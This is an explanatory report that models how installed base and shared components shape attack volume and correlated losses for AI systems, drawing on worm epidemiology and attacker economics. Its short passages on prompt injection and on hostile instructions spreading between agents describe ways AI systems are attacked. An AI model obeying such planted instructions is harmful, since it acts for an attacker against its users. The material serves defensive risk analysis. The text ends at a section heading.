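# How deployment scale and software monoculture affect the volume of attacks on AI systems

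## What is being counted, and what AI systems share

An AI system consists of a machine-learning model and the software around it, which includes the program that runs the model, the code that feeds it text and passes on its answers, and often tools for searching, sending messages or changing files. A system that uses such tools over several steps on a user's behalf is an agent. All of these parts have flaws that attackers look for. Some attacks are familiar from ordinary computing, such as breaking into a server that has no password. Others are specific to language models, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in text that the model will read and may obey.

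Many operators build their systems from the same few models and open-source packages. Security researchers borrow the farming term "monoculture" for a population in which most members share a component and therefore its flaws. A large installed base (many running copies) may attract attackers, and a shared flaw may let one attack work everywhere. People often raise these two concerns together, but they involve different numbers, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. More copies and more sharing could mean more attacks on each system, more attacks that succeed, or only larger losses at the same moment.

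### Attempts, compromises and joint losses

An attack attempt is one hostile action aimed at a system, whether or not it works. A compromise is an attempt that succeeds, so that the system acts for the attacker or gives up data or access. Over a stated period,

compromises = N × a × p

where N is the installed base, a is the average number of attempts per system, and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The total attack volume is N × a; the volume per system is a alone. Take 1,000 assistants that each receive five attempts a month, of which one in 500 works. That makes 5,000 attempts and ten compromises. With 10,000 assistants and the same a and p there are 50,000 attempts and 100 compromises, and no operator is worse off than before. A tenfold rise in reported attacks is therefore compatible with no change at all in the risk to any one system.

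Growth in N can also raise or lower the other two factors. A larger population may make it worthwhile for attackers to put in more effort, which raises a. But if the number of attackers stays the same, they spread their attention over more systems, and a falls. More users find and report more bugs, which lowers p, while later and less careful adopters raise it.

Sharing mainly affects p, because an exploit (a working method of using a flaw) that works on one copy works on the others. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004), a blog post on the economics of the problem, separated this effect from the appeal of common products to attackers. Infections of common products spread fast because the next machine probably runs the same software. The post called the extra risk from both effects the "monoculture penalty". It also argued that defenders who adopt a popular product consider their own penalty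 but have no reason to care that they raise everyone else's. The post reported no measurements and ended by inviting an economist to build the model.

Attackers' incentives affect a, and they also complicate the formula. Multiplying the averages is correct only when attackers choose systems without regard to how weak they are. Suppose that attempts succeed 10% of the time against 100 of 1,000 systems and never against the other 900, so that p averages 1%. A thousand attempts spread evenly across all the systems would produce ten expected successes, while a thousand aimed only at the weak systems would produce 100.

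The number of systems compromised together depends on how successful attacks are correlated, which depends on what the systems have in common. The formula does not include this number.

### The layers that AI systems share

| Layer | Example | What dependent systems have in common | Who has to act on a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models | Learned behaviour, including its weaknesses | The developer retrains, then each operator replaces the model |
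| Distilled descendant (a small model trained to imitate a larger one) | distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier | Some of the parent's behaviour, sometimes its file format | The maker of each descendant |
| Inference server (loads a model and answers requests) | vLLM | Code that faces the network | Maintainers, then every operator |
| Gateway library (routes requests to several model providers) | LiteLLM | Code in the path of every request, often with access keys | Maintainers, then every operator |
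| Agent framework (runs the loop between model and tools) | LangChain | The rules by which model output becomes action | Maintainers, then every operator |
| Tool connector | GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools | Access to the same outside service | The connector's publisher, and operators who run their own copy |
| Skill marketplace (a catalogue of add-on instructions and code for agents) | ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent | Trust in the catalogue and its publishers | The marketplace, then everyone who installed the item |

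Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) mapped part of this structure in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a public site where developers exchange models and programs, and traced dependencies to 109,211 models and 8,862 libraries. Of the models, 42.8% rely on other models. They also gathered known problems: 1,229 for libraries, 325 for models, 50 for applications and 18 for datasets. Libraries have public vulnerability databases, while the researchers had to search user discussions for problems in the rest, so the higher count for libraries may not mean they are the weakest layer. The map is also incomplete, because only 2,008 of the applications stated which models they used.

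A flaw can spread widely through such a structure. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, many because their file format can run hidden code when a program loads the model. They found references to these models in more than 5,000 code repositories, 185 software packages and over 1,200 deployed applications. Developers had also fine-tuned 419 further models from them. The sentiment classifier in the table had over 655,000 downloads, 24 descendants and references in 449 repositories. The team saw no check of a model's origin in the recurring code patterns around the flagged models, and developers mostly relied on permissive defaults or switched safeguards off.

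These counts measure exposure. A reference in a repository is not an attempted attack or a compromise, and a flagged model does no harm if nobody loads it. The sharing is also very uneven. The search found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in at least one project and found no use of the rest.

The upper layers of the table are newer and less well documented. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes gateways, orchestration tools and inference servers as software that changes quickly and often runs outside hardened environments, and notes that malicious code in a popular gateway library would be in the path of every request. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats the supply chains of models, agents and the Model Context Protocol as separate kinds of threat. Two connectors that use the protocol share its design even if they have no code in common, so a list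 of packages would not show everything they share.

### One hosted copy or many installed ones

A model that a company hosts for customers to use over the internet is one service in a handful of versions, not many identical copies. The provider may run it on thousands of machines but can change it for everybody in an afternoon. By contrast, a flaw in installed software remains in each copy until its operator updates it, and some operators never do.

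This affects what N means. If someone plants a prompt injection in a document that a company's assistant will read, the target is that assistant, and N counts the assistants built on the model. If someone breaks into the provider, the target is one service, so N is 1, but every customer may be harmed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave a third case, in which an attacker floods a widely used AI service with traffic, disrupting infrastructure that relies on it. The joint loss could then be very large even if no system is compromised.

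Computer scientists faced the same trade-off when organisations began to move many servers onto shared machines. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a report on a workshop for the US Air Force, observed that operators can watch servers more closely when they are located together, but that an attacker who takes over the layer beneath them controls them all. A hosted model involves a similar trade-off, because fixes and bad changes both reach all its users at once.

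### The same average, a different spread

Sharing can change the outcome of attacks without changing the expected number of compromises. Suppose an attacker tries all of 1,000 systems, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use.

If the flaws are independent, the expected number of compromised systems is 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The number will nearly always be between 3 and 17, and the chance that it is zero is about 1 in 23,000. If all 1,000 systems run the same component and the flaw is in that component, there is a 99% chance that none are compromised and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

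Most real populations lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the flaws of any two systems, the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where p here is the chance of a usable flaw. A correlation of only 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 32, ten times the value for independent flaws. The overlap among actual models has to be measured by experiment, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes to do this by counting the different attacks needed to exploit every model in a pool.

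A single operator has no reason to prefer either case, since its risk is 1% in both. The difference matters to an insurer, a regulator or anyone else who depends on many of the systems at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses British finance, argues that when firms build on the same few outside models, no single firm can see the shared dependency from the inside or remove it with its own controls.

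### The monoculture argument and the replies to it

Researchers had compared uniform computers with uniform crops in the 1990s, but *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper by seven security specialists on Microsoft's dominance, made the argument a public controversy. The trade association that published it had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

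Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. A worm, which copies itself from one compromised machine to the next, would therefore usually find Windows on its next target. Geer and colleagues distinguished two defences, redundancy and diversification. Redundancy, or keeping spare copies, protects against random faults because the spares seldom fail at the same moment. It does not protect against an attack that can reach every copy and exploit the same flaw in each. Diversification is the remedy for such attacks, and they proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in government or in a critical industry.

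They also argued that the number of connected computers was growing fastest among ordinary users with little skill, and that unpatched flaws accumulated on those users' machines. The patch against the Slammer worm was six months old when the worm struck. In the terms above, p rises with N. Their case rests on market shares, worm outbreaks and the analogy with farming. It doesn't compare attack rates across platforms, so it supports the claim about joint losses much better than any claim about attempts per system.

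One of the seven, Bruce Schneier (2010), later qualified it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He pointed out that the Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%, because machines with identical software still have different firewalls, settings and patches. Similarly, Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, recalls that more than 70% of American farmers grew one variety of corn in 1970, but that year's blight destroyed somewhat over 15% of the North American crop.

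Schneier also thought that two varieties are little better than one, and the 1,000-system example supports this. The standard deviation falls only from 99 to about 70 under a 50% cap, with 500 systems on each of two platforms. It takes ten equal platforms to bring it down to 31. The platforms also have to differ in substance. A column in Communications of the ACM objected that the available operating systems were similar, that their developers had learned from common sources, and that programmers working separately overlook the same cases. The objection applies easily to language models trained on overlapping data.

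The most thorough reply came from the Air Force workshop, which Schneider ran with Ken Birman. The Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop machines, and Schneider and Birman sorted the attacks it might face by cause. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine was set up. A monoculture helps against these because experts can prepare one locked-down configuration for everybody. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit a machine's assumption that its neighbours are safe. Diversity makes these worse because the attacker can enter through whichever machine is weakest. If the 1,000 systems trust one another so fully that compromising one gives access to the rest, total loss is almost certain when their flaws are independent, but has only a 1% chance when they share a single component.

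Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Automated diversity means making small random changes to each copy, such as a different layout in memory, that preserve its function but can make an exploit fail. These changes don't always work, and they often turn a compromise into a crash. The workshop participants also had no figures on how common each class of attack was, so they had to weigh the arguments by judgement.

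The reply is strong for some layers of an AI system and weak for others. An inference server that its operator left open to the internet is a configuration failure, and a shared safe default would lower p across the whole installed base. The permissive defaults that Nguyen and colleagues found raise it. Prompt injection is harder to classify, but a hostile instruction in ordinary language looks like an attack on the meaning of an interface. According to Schneider's workshop report, random changes to code offer no defence against such attacks.

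The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with government-nominated advisers from over 30 countries, presents the current form of this argument for AI. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which creates single points of failure where one vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. They add that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways, and that repairs after deployment are difficult because they disrupt operations. These points concern joint losses and include no estimate of how often anyone attacks these systems, or of whether a widely used model draws more attempts per user than a rare one. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that little research existed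 on predicting or mitigating such failures, and that the risk is hard to assess without reliable ways to predict how they spread.

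## Epidemic models: how far an attack spreads by itself

A shared flaw matters most when the attack copies itself, because every compromised system then launches attacks of its own. In 1991 Kephart and White adapted the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses, according to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007). Later work on worms uses much the same equations to calculate how fast an attack spreads, whether it dies out, and how many systems it reaches. Population size affects these results differently for different kinds of worm.

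### Infection without recovery

The simplest model has two states, susceptible (vulnerable but clean) and infected, and is known as SI. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable hosts, a host being any computer on the network. Let β be the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host finds and compromises per unit of time at the start, when nearly all are clean. Later, a share i of its hits land on hosts that already have the worm, so only β(1 − i) of them cause new infections. The infected share therefore grows as

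di/dt = βi(1 − i), with the solution i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half the hosts are infected. The curve is S-shaped. At first the number of infected hosts doubles every (ln 2)/β, and then growth slows as clean targets run out. Every vulnerable host is infected in the end, and β only determines how soon.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this curve to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. They assumed that infected hosts pick targets at random and at the same speed, and that nobody patches during the outbreak. Hourly counts of probes at one site gave β = 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, used a far larger sensor, a block of unused addresses covering 1/256 of the internet. They counted more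 than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours and fitted β = 1.6.

The two groups agree well on the shape of the curve. But each estimated β from the outbreak it was describing, so neither fit explains why β had that value.

### Scanning worms depend on the number of vulnerable hosts

Code Red found its victims by trying internet addresses at random. There were 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If N of them belong to vulnerable hosts, each scan finds one with probability N/2^32, and a host that makes r scans per second has

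β = rN / 2^32.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues state the model in this form in *Internet Quarantine*. N counts only vulnerable copies, so it is at most the installed base. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that β is proportional to N, because a random scan finds more widespread software more often. They also remarked that the infection curve depends on β and not on the number of machines, which is true for a given β.

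Slammer allows a better test, because researchers measured its scanning rate separately. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, an infected host made about 4,000 scans per second on average in the early phase, and at least 75,000 hosts were infected. The formula gives

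β = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.070 per second,

and so a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. The reported doubling time was 8.5 seconds, give or take one.

That is close, but the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Moore and colleagues equate a doubling time of 8.5 seconds with a rate of 7 new infections per minute for each infected host. In the SI model, a rate of 7 per minute means doubling every 5.9 seconds, while 8.5 seconds is roughly the time for growth by a factor of 2.7. (Their 37-minute doubling time for Code Red appears to be the same mistake, since it is 60 divided by 1.6.) The formula requires about 88,000 vulnerable hosts to give a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, or about 125,000 to give a rate of 7 per minute. Both are possible because 75,000 is a lower bound, as errors in Slammer's random number generator hid some infected hosts from the sensors. So the formula predicts the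 growth rate from independent measurements to within a factor of 1.7 at worst, for a worm about a hundred times faster than Code Red.

In the next table, the scanning rate stays at 4,000 per second and only the number of vulnerable hosts changes. For the last column, the outbreak starts with one infected host.

| Vulnerable hosts | β per second | Doubling time | Time until 90% are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
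| 75,000 | 0.070 | 9.9 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 37,500 | 0.035 | 19.8 seconds | 6.1 minutes |
| 20,000 | 0.019 | 37 seconds | 10.8 minutes |
| 7,500 | 0.007 | 99 seconds | 26.5 minutes |

Halving the vulnerable population doubles the doubling time and spares half the hosts, but the worm still infects all the rest. It infects even a population a tenth the size in under half an hour. Administrators needed most of an hour to start filtering Slammer's traffic widely, so the delay would not have helped them. Moore and colleagues likewise concluded that a worm that scans fast enough can spread quickly even among hosts running rare software. They estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of fewer than about 20,000 hosts in under an hour, although security specialists had thought populations that small were fairly safe from scanning worms.

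The SI curve fits the start of the Slammer outbreak very well and then overshoots. It reaches 90% infection in three minutes, while the real worm took about ten. If all 75,000 hosts had scanned at full speed, they would have sent 300 million scans per second. The observed peak was a little over 55 million, because the worm had filled the network connections it needed to spread.

Code Red's two outbreaks provide a natural test of how N affects a worm's growth. The worm stopped spreading by design after 19 July and restarted on 1 August with the same code, after some owners had patched their machines. Staniford and colleagues fitted β = 0.7 to the second outbreak and inferred that slightly under 40% of the vulnerable hosts remained. Direct counts by Moore and colleagues show a smaller fall. They probed 10,000 of the July victims each day and found that 32% had been patched before the worm returned.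 On its first day back, they saw 275,000 infected addresses, 77% of the July number. If β were proportional to N, those counts would put it between 1.2 and 1.4. The worm did grow more slowly when there were fewer vulnerable hosts, but something else must also have slowed it. Part of the reason may be that some internet providers had blocked web traffic to and from their customers.

Scanning also makes the number of attempts per system, the factor a in the previous section's formula, depend on the size of the installed base. When a share i of the N vulnerable hosts is infected, every address on the internet receives riN/2^32 scans per second, which equals βi. More vulnerable copies mean more attempts against everyone, including people who run other software. At Slammer's peak, each address received a scan about every 78 seconds on average. The rate had risen because the worm spread, without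 any attacker deciding to attack more often. Nearly all of the scans failed because only about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable host.

### Recovery, reinfection and the threshold

In the SI model infected hosts stay infected. Code Red lived only in memory, so a reboot removed it, but the rebooted machine was as vulnerable as before. The SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible again) describes this case. If hosts are cleaned at rate δ, so that an infection lasts 1/δ on average,

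di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi.

One infected host in a clean population infects β others per unit of time for a period of 1/δ, so the basic reproduction number is R0 = β/δ. Below R0 = 1 each infection fails to replace itself and the outbreak dies out. Above 1 it grows until new infections and cleanings balance. Setting di/dt to zero gives the steady state

i* = 1 − 1/R0.

At R0 = 2, the infection persists indefinitely, with half of the vulnerable hosts infected at any time. Cleaning machines without patching them would have achieved very little against Code Red. If every infected machine had been rebooted once a day to clear the worm, R0 would have been 1.8 × 24, or about 43, and about 98% of vulnerable hosts would have been infected at any time.

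A patch removes the host from the susceptible population for good. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), with shares s, i and z,

ds/dt = −βsi, di/dt = βsi − δi, dz/dt = δi.

R0 is again β/δ and the threshold is again 1, but the outbreak now always ends. It starts to shrink when the susceptible share falls below 1/R0. Dividing the first equation by the third gives s = e^(−R0·z), and since no infected hosts remain at the end, the share that was ever infected solves

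z = 1 − e^(−R0·z).

The share of machines eventually infected is about 80% for R0 = 2 and 31% for R0 = 1.2. Actual patching differs from the model because owners also patch uninfected machines and react to events. In the last week of July 2001, the patched share of Code Red's victims rose by about 1.5% a day, far too slowly to affect a worm whose infections doubled in under half an hour. The share jumped from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned.

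If a host infected by a scanning worm makes M scans before somebody cleans or blocks it, and N hosts are vulnerable, then R0 = MN/2^32. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, proved that the worm is certain to die out if and only if M is no more than 2^32/N, which means R0 is at most 1. The limit is 11,930 scans per infected host for Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts, and 35,791 for Slammer, for which they assumed 120,000. A host infected with Slammer made 35,791 scans in nine seconds.

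At 10 scans per second, the time limit for containing Code Red is just under 20 minutes. Moore and colleagues found the same limit by simulation in *Internet Quarantine*, where the worm stopped if all networks blocked each infected address within 20 minutes. With any longer delay, it would eventually reach every vulnerable host. If twice as many hosts were vulnerable, defenders would have only ten minutes. The number of hosts running a flawed program thus affects both how fast a scanning worm spreads and whether a given defence can stop it.

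R0 is an average, and an outbreak that starts from one machine depends heavily on luck. If the number of victims per infected host varies as it would with random scanning, an attack with R0 = 1.5 still dies out in about 42% of cases. An attack with R0 below 1 can also infect quite a few machines before it stops. Sellke and colleagues considered a limit of 10,000 scans per host, which makes R0 about 0.84 for Code Red. They calculated a 99% probability that the total would stay under 360 hosts. When R0 is above 1, chance mainly affects timing. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a Code Red-like worm, Moore and colleagues found that an average of 55% of hosts were infected after four hours, but the 95th percentile was 80%.

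### Attacks that travel through contacts depend on shares

A worm that spreads by email does not search the address space. It goes to the people in its victim's address book, and a hostile message that one AI agent passes to another travels in a similar way. Suppose an infected system contacts c others per unit of time, a share f of them is vulnerable, and the attack works on a vulnerable one with probability q. Then

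β = c × f × q,

and the total number of systems does not appear. An attack among 10,000 assistants that each write to 20 others starts no faster than one among 1,000 assistants with 20 contacts each. It can reach more systems in the end, but the share it reaches is the same. Size matters only indirectly, for instance if assistants in a larger population also have more contacts, which raises c.

If deployment doubles and every product keeps its market share, a scanning worm spreads twice as fast, but a contact-borne attack spreads at the same rate. If monoculture increases instead, with the targeted product doubling its share of a fixed population, both spread twice as fast. Inference servers that answer anyone on the internet are open to scanning, so the spread of an attack on them depends on the number of vulnerable servers. The spread of prompt injections between agents depends on how many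 of an agent's contacts would obey them.

Now replace the uniform population with k variants that are equally common, mixed at random, and immune to attacks on one another. Only one contact in k is vulnerable to a given attack, so R0 falls to R0/k. The outbreak ends if k is greater than R0. If k is smaller, the attack persists within its own variant, at a level of 1 − k/R0 in the SIS model. As a share of all systems that is

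(1/k)(1 − k/R0) = 1/k − 1/R0.

| R0 in a uniform population | Variants (k) | R0/k | Infected at any time, share of all systems (SIS) | Ever infected in a large outbreak, share of all systems (SIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 17% | 29% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | dies out | dies out |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 42% | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 17% | 24% |
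| 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 2% | 3% |

Two variants greatly reduce the spread of an attack with R0 = 3, but against R0 = 12 they do little more than protect the half of the population running the other variant. In this model, the 50% cap on operating systems that Geer and colleagues proposed would end outbreaks with R0 below 2 and only slow the others. If infected systems never recover, R0 is unlimited and no number of variants stops the attack. Splitting the population then slows the attack and confines it to one variant, but every system running that variant is still infected. The same division by the number of variants, k, applies to scanning worms, because each variant has N/k hosts. Even with daily reboots, containing Code Red would have required more than 43 variants of the web server.

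The division by k depends on three conditions that may not hold for AI systems.

One assumption is that each variant is fully immune to attacks on the others. If an attack also works on the other variants, at a fraction x of the rate for its own, the reproduction number with k equally common variants is R0 × (1 + (k − 1)x)/k. With R0 = 3 and four variants, the outbreak dies out if x is zero but survives if x is above 1/9. A fairly small amount of transfer can therefore undo the benefit of having several variants, so experiments on whether one attack works on many models are important.

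The assumption of random mixing is also doubtful. A model with 25% of the market may be the only one a particular company uses. If 90% of an agent's contacts are agents at the same company running the same model, f is at least 0.9 inside the company, and an attack spreads there almost as it would in a complete monoculture, though it crosses to other companies less often. A national market can therefore look diverse even when most contacts are between identical systems.

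Variants are also seldom equally common. An attack on a variant with share f of the population has a reproduction number of f × R0. If one model has 70% of the population and nine others share the rest, an attack on the most common model has a reproduction number of 0.7 × R0, compared with 0.1 × R0 if all ten were equally common.

### Uneven networks and the vanishing threshold

In the model so far, every system has about the same number of contacts. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested the standard theory on simulated networks with this property. Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which infected systems are cleaned. If systems have ⟨d⟩ links on average, R0 is λ⟨d⟩, so the threshold should be at λ = 1/⟨d⟩. The simulated systems had six links on average, and the infection died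 out below λ = 0.164, very near the predicted 1/6 (0.167).

Most communication networks have hubs, however, and a hub counts twice. It is more likely than others to receive the infection, because more links lead to it, and it then passes the infection to more hosts. Their equations for uneven networks put the threshold at

λc = ⟨d⟩ / ⟨d²⟩,

where ⟨d²⟩ is the average of the squared number of contacts. Take a population in which 99% of agents have 5 contacts and 1% have 105. The average is still 6, but ⟨d²⟩ is 135 instead of 36, and the threshold falls from 0.167 to 0.044. An attack almost four times weaker can now persist. Protecting the hubs works just as strongly in the other direction: if that 1% is immune and the links are random, the threshold for the rest rises to about 0.23.

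In a scale-free network, the share of hosts with d contacts falls off as d^(−γ). When γ is between 2 and 3, a range that includes estimates for the internet, ⟨d²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and the epidemic threshold goes to zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) showed this in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They simulated networks of up to 8.5 million hosts and found that infections could persist at any spreading rate if the network was large enough.

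An attack can persist while infecting few hosts. In the simulated network, with γ = 3 and an average of six links per host, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is 7% at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. A network where every host has six links would have no infections at either rate.

They thought this solved a puzzle about real viruses. In reports on 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, strains that survived their first two months typically lasted 6 to 14 months, although antivirus updates appeared within days or weeks. Yet these strains infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the ordinary model, infection stays at a low, stable level only if the spreading rate is just above the threshold, and it would be odd if every virus had such a rate. In a network with no threshold, infection levels are low over a wide range of rates. This fits the pattern well, but the evidence is indirect,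 because they did not measure who exchanged files or email with whom and assumed that those contacts have the same form as the internet.

Real networks are also finite, so the largest hub has a limited number of contacts, ⟨d²⟩ is finite, and there is a threshold after all. For the simulated type of network, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.072 with 10,000 hosts and 0.048 with a million. The total number of hosts therefore does affect contact-borne spread, but weakly, since a hundredfold increase lowers the threshold by a third. In the simulations, too, infections lasted longer on larger networks.

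Clustering also slows an outbreak. If an agent's contacts are also in contact with one another, much of what a newly infected agent sends goes to systems that are already infected, so the infection spreads more slowly than expected from R0. The survey of complex networks reports that some scale-free networks with correlated links have an epidemic threshold above zero. Later work found a zero threshold for γ between 2 and 3, but only where there are no higher-order correlations, so it does not establish whether the threshold is zero in networks made up of closely knit groups. Companies that run agents in separate teams may well have such networks.

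### The attack has to exist first

All these equations assume that a working attack has already been released. Given β and δ, they predict how many attempts its copies will make and how many systems will be infected. Applying them to AI agents requires infection rates measured in agents, which a later section covers. It also requires assuming that the first victim is random, but an attacker who can choose where to start will often do better than a random start.

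Epidemic models don't predict how often attackers release self-spreading attacks. If attackers release L worms a year, the yearly number of compromises is L times the average outbreak size, and the models give only the outbreak size. Researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions about L from them. Staniford and colleagues expected worm authors to concentrate on very widely deployed, uniform services, where a worm spreads faster and infects more machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) wrote in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that fast scanning had made smaller populations more attractive to attack. Both are reasonable guesses about what attackers want, but they suggest different targets. Neither follows from the growth rate alone, because a worm's author also weighs effort and expense against the expected return.

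Tens of thousands of servers on the internet were vulnerable to Slammer during the six months between the patch and the worm's release. By the formula, a worm released on any of those days would have spread within minutes, yet no such outbreak occurred until Slammer.

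## Economic models: when a large installed base attracts attackers

Economic models start with the attacker's decision whether to develop an attack, which epidemic models leave out. They treat attacking as a business in which someone pays once for an exploit and then uses it on every system they can reach. A larger installed base spreads that cost over more victims, so a platform is worth attacking only once it reaches a certain size.

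### The decision to attack

Keep N for the installed base and p for the success probability, and let v be the average value of a compromise to the attacker, F the fixed cost of developing the attack, and m the marginal cost of each target. If the attacker tries every copy once,

profit = N(pv − m) − F,

and the attack pays only if

N > F / (pv − m).

When m is greater than pv, every attempt loses money, so no installed base is large enough to make the attack profitable. Attackers with limited time also compare the profit with what they could earn elsewhere, so a profitable attack may still not attract them.

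The fixed cost covers finding a flaw, turning it into an exploit and testing it. For a prompt injection, this is mostly the cost of searching for instructions that work, which can take more effort against one model than another. The marginal cost covers delivering the attack to one more system and handling whatever that system returns.

The value of a compromise, v, depends on what the AI system has access to. An inference server gives the attacker computing time to use or resell until the owner notices the load or the bill. A gateway library may hold access keys for several model providers. An assistant can reveal the documents and conversations it has read. If an agent can make payments, change code or log in to other services, v also includes whatever the attacker can do with those permissions.

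An attacker's gain may be quite different from the owner's loss. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, point out that a thief who takes money can gain at most what the victim loses, but someone who secretly uses another person's machine may gain a lot while the owner loses little. They also cite persistent reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar, which suggests that turning access into money is hard. The credit available through a stolen access key is therefore a poor guide to v.

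Averages can also hide large differences between agents. If every compromised agent provides $5 worth of computing time and one in 1,000 also has access to $5,000 that the attacker can take, the average value is $10, but nearly all of the agents are worth $5.

### Splitting the market helps only within a band of costs

If an attacker targets 100,000 systems on one platform, compromises 20% of them, earns $10 from each compromise and has no marginal cost, the attack brings in 100,000 × 0.2 × $10 = $200,000. After paying $50,000 for the exploit, the attacker makes a profit of $150,000. These figures are illustrative, not market prices.

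If the same systems were divided among five platforms of 20,000, each needing its own exploit, each platform would bring in $40,000. A profit-seeking attacker would leave all five alone if an exploit cost $50,000. But if an exploit cost only $20,000, the attacker would make a profit of $20,000 on each platform and compromise as many systems as before.

The split therefore deters the attack only if the exploit costs between $40,000 and $200,000. Above $200,000, the attack would be unprofitable even without the split. Below $40,000, the split reduces the attacker's profit but protects nobody. In general, splitting into k equal platforms deters attacks when F is between Npv/k and Npv. With ten platforms, the lower limit would fall to $20,000.

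A marginal cost of $1 per attempt halves the attacker's income and shifts this band to between $20,000 and $100,000. If one platform has 70% of the systems and nine others share the rest equally, attacking the largest brings in $140,000 and attacking each of the others about $6,700. An exploit that costs $50,000 is then profitable only against the largest platform.

All this assumes that an exploit for one platform is useless on the others. Suppose instead that the first exploit costs $50,000 and that the attacker can adapt it to each further platform for less. Attacking all five is then profitable as long as each adaptation costs less than $37,500. Five products built on the same library may need no adaptation at all, in which case they are effectively one platform of 100,000.

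If software has only one possible exploit, the number of attempts per system jumps from zero to one when the installed base passes the break-even size, and further growth has no effect. Actual software has many flaws, so the increase is more gradual. Suppose four flaws would cost $10,000, $30,000, $90,000 and $270,000 to exploit, and each exploit earns the attacker $10 from every system on the platform. Attackers could then profit from the three cheapest exploits on a platform of 20,000 systems and from all four on a platform of 100,000, so a fivefold increase in the installed base raises attempts per system from three to four. The size of this effect depends on how exploit costs are distributed, but it is a reason to expect attempts per system to rise with popularity.

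### When a smaller rival becomes the better target

A small platform can be a better target than a large one if its defences are weaker. O'Donnell (2008) used this idea in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* to predict when criminals would turn to Macs. He assumed that every computer is worth the same amount, that everyone on the dominant platform runs antivirus software that blocks a fraction d of new malware, and that nobody on the rival platform runs any.

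If the dominant platform has a share f of all computers, an attack on it has an expected value proportional to (1 − d)f. An attack on the rival has an expected value proportional to 1 − f. The two are equal when f = 1/(2 − d), so the rival becomes the better target when its own share is greater than

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

| Share of attacks blocked on the dominant platform (d) | Share at which the rival becomes the better target |
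|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

O'Donnell assumed that d was 80%, which gives a threshold of 16.7%. Better protection on the dominant platform lowers the threshold, because attackers who succeed less often there will accept a smaller target. By the same argument, if the provider of the leading AI model filters out most attacks and its competitors do not, the competitors become attractive targets at a lower market share.

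The formula contains only shares, so it gives the same answer for a thousand computers as for a billion. Fixed costs bring size back in. If moving to the rival platform costs S and there are N computers worth v each, the threshold becomes

(1 − d + S/(Nv)) / (2 − d).

With d at 80%, S at $50,000 and 100,000 computers worth $10 each, the threshold is 20.8%. With a million computers, it falls to 17.1%. As the whole market grows, the cost of switching matters less, so attackers become interested in rivals with smaller shares.

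### What happened to Macs

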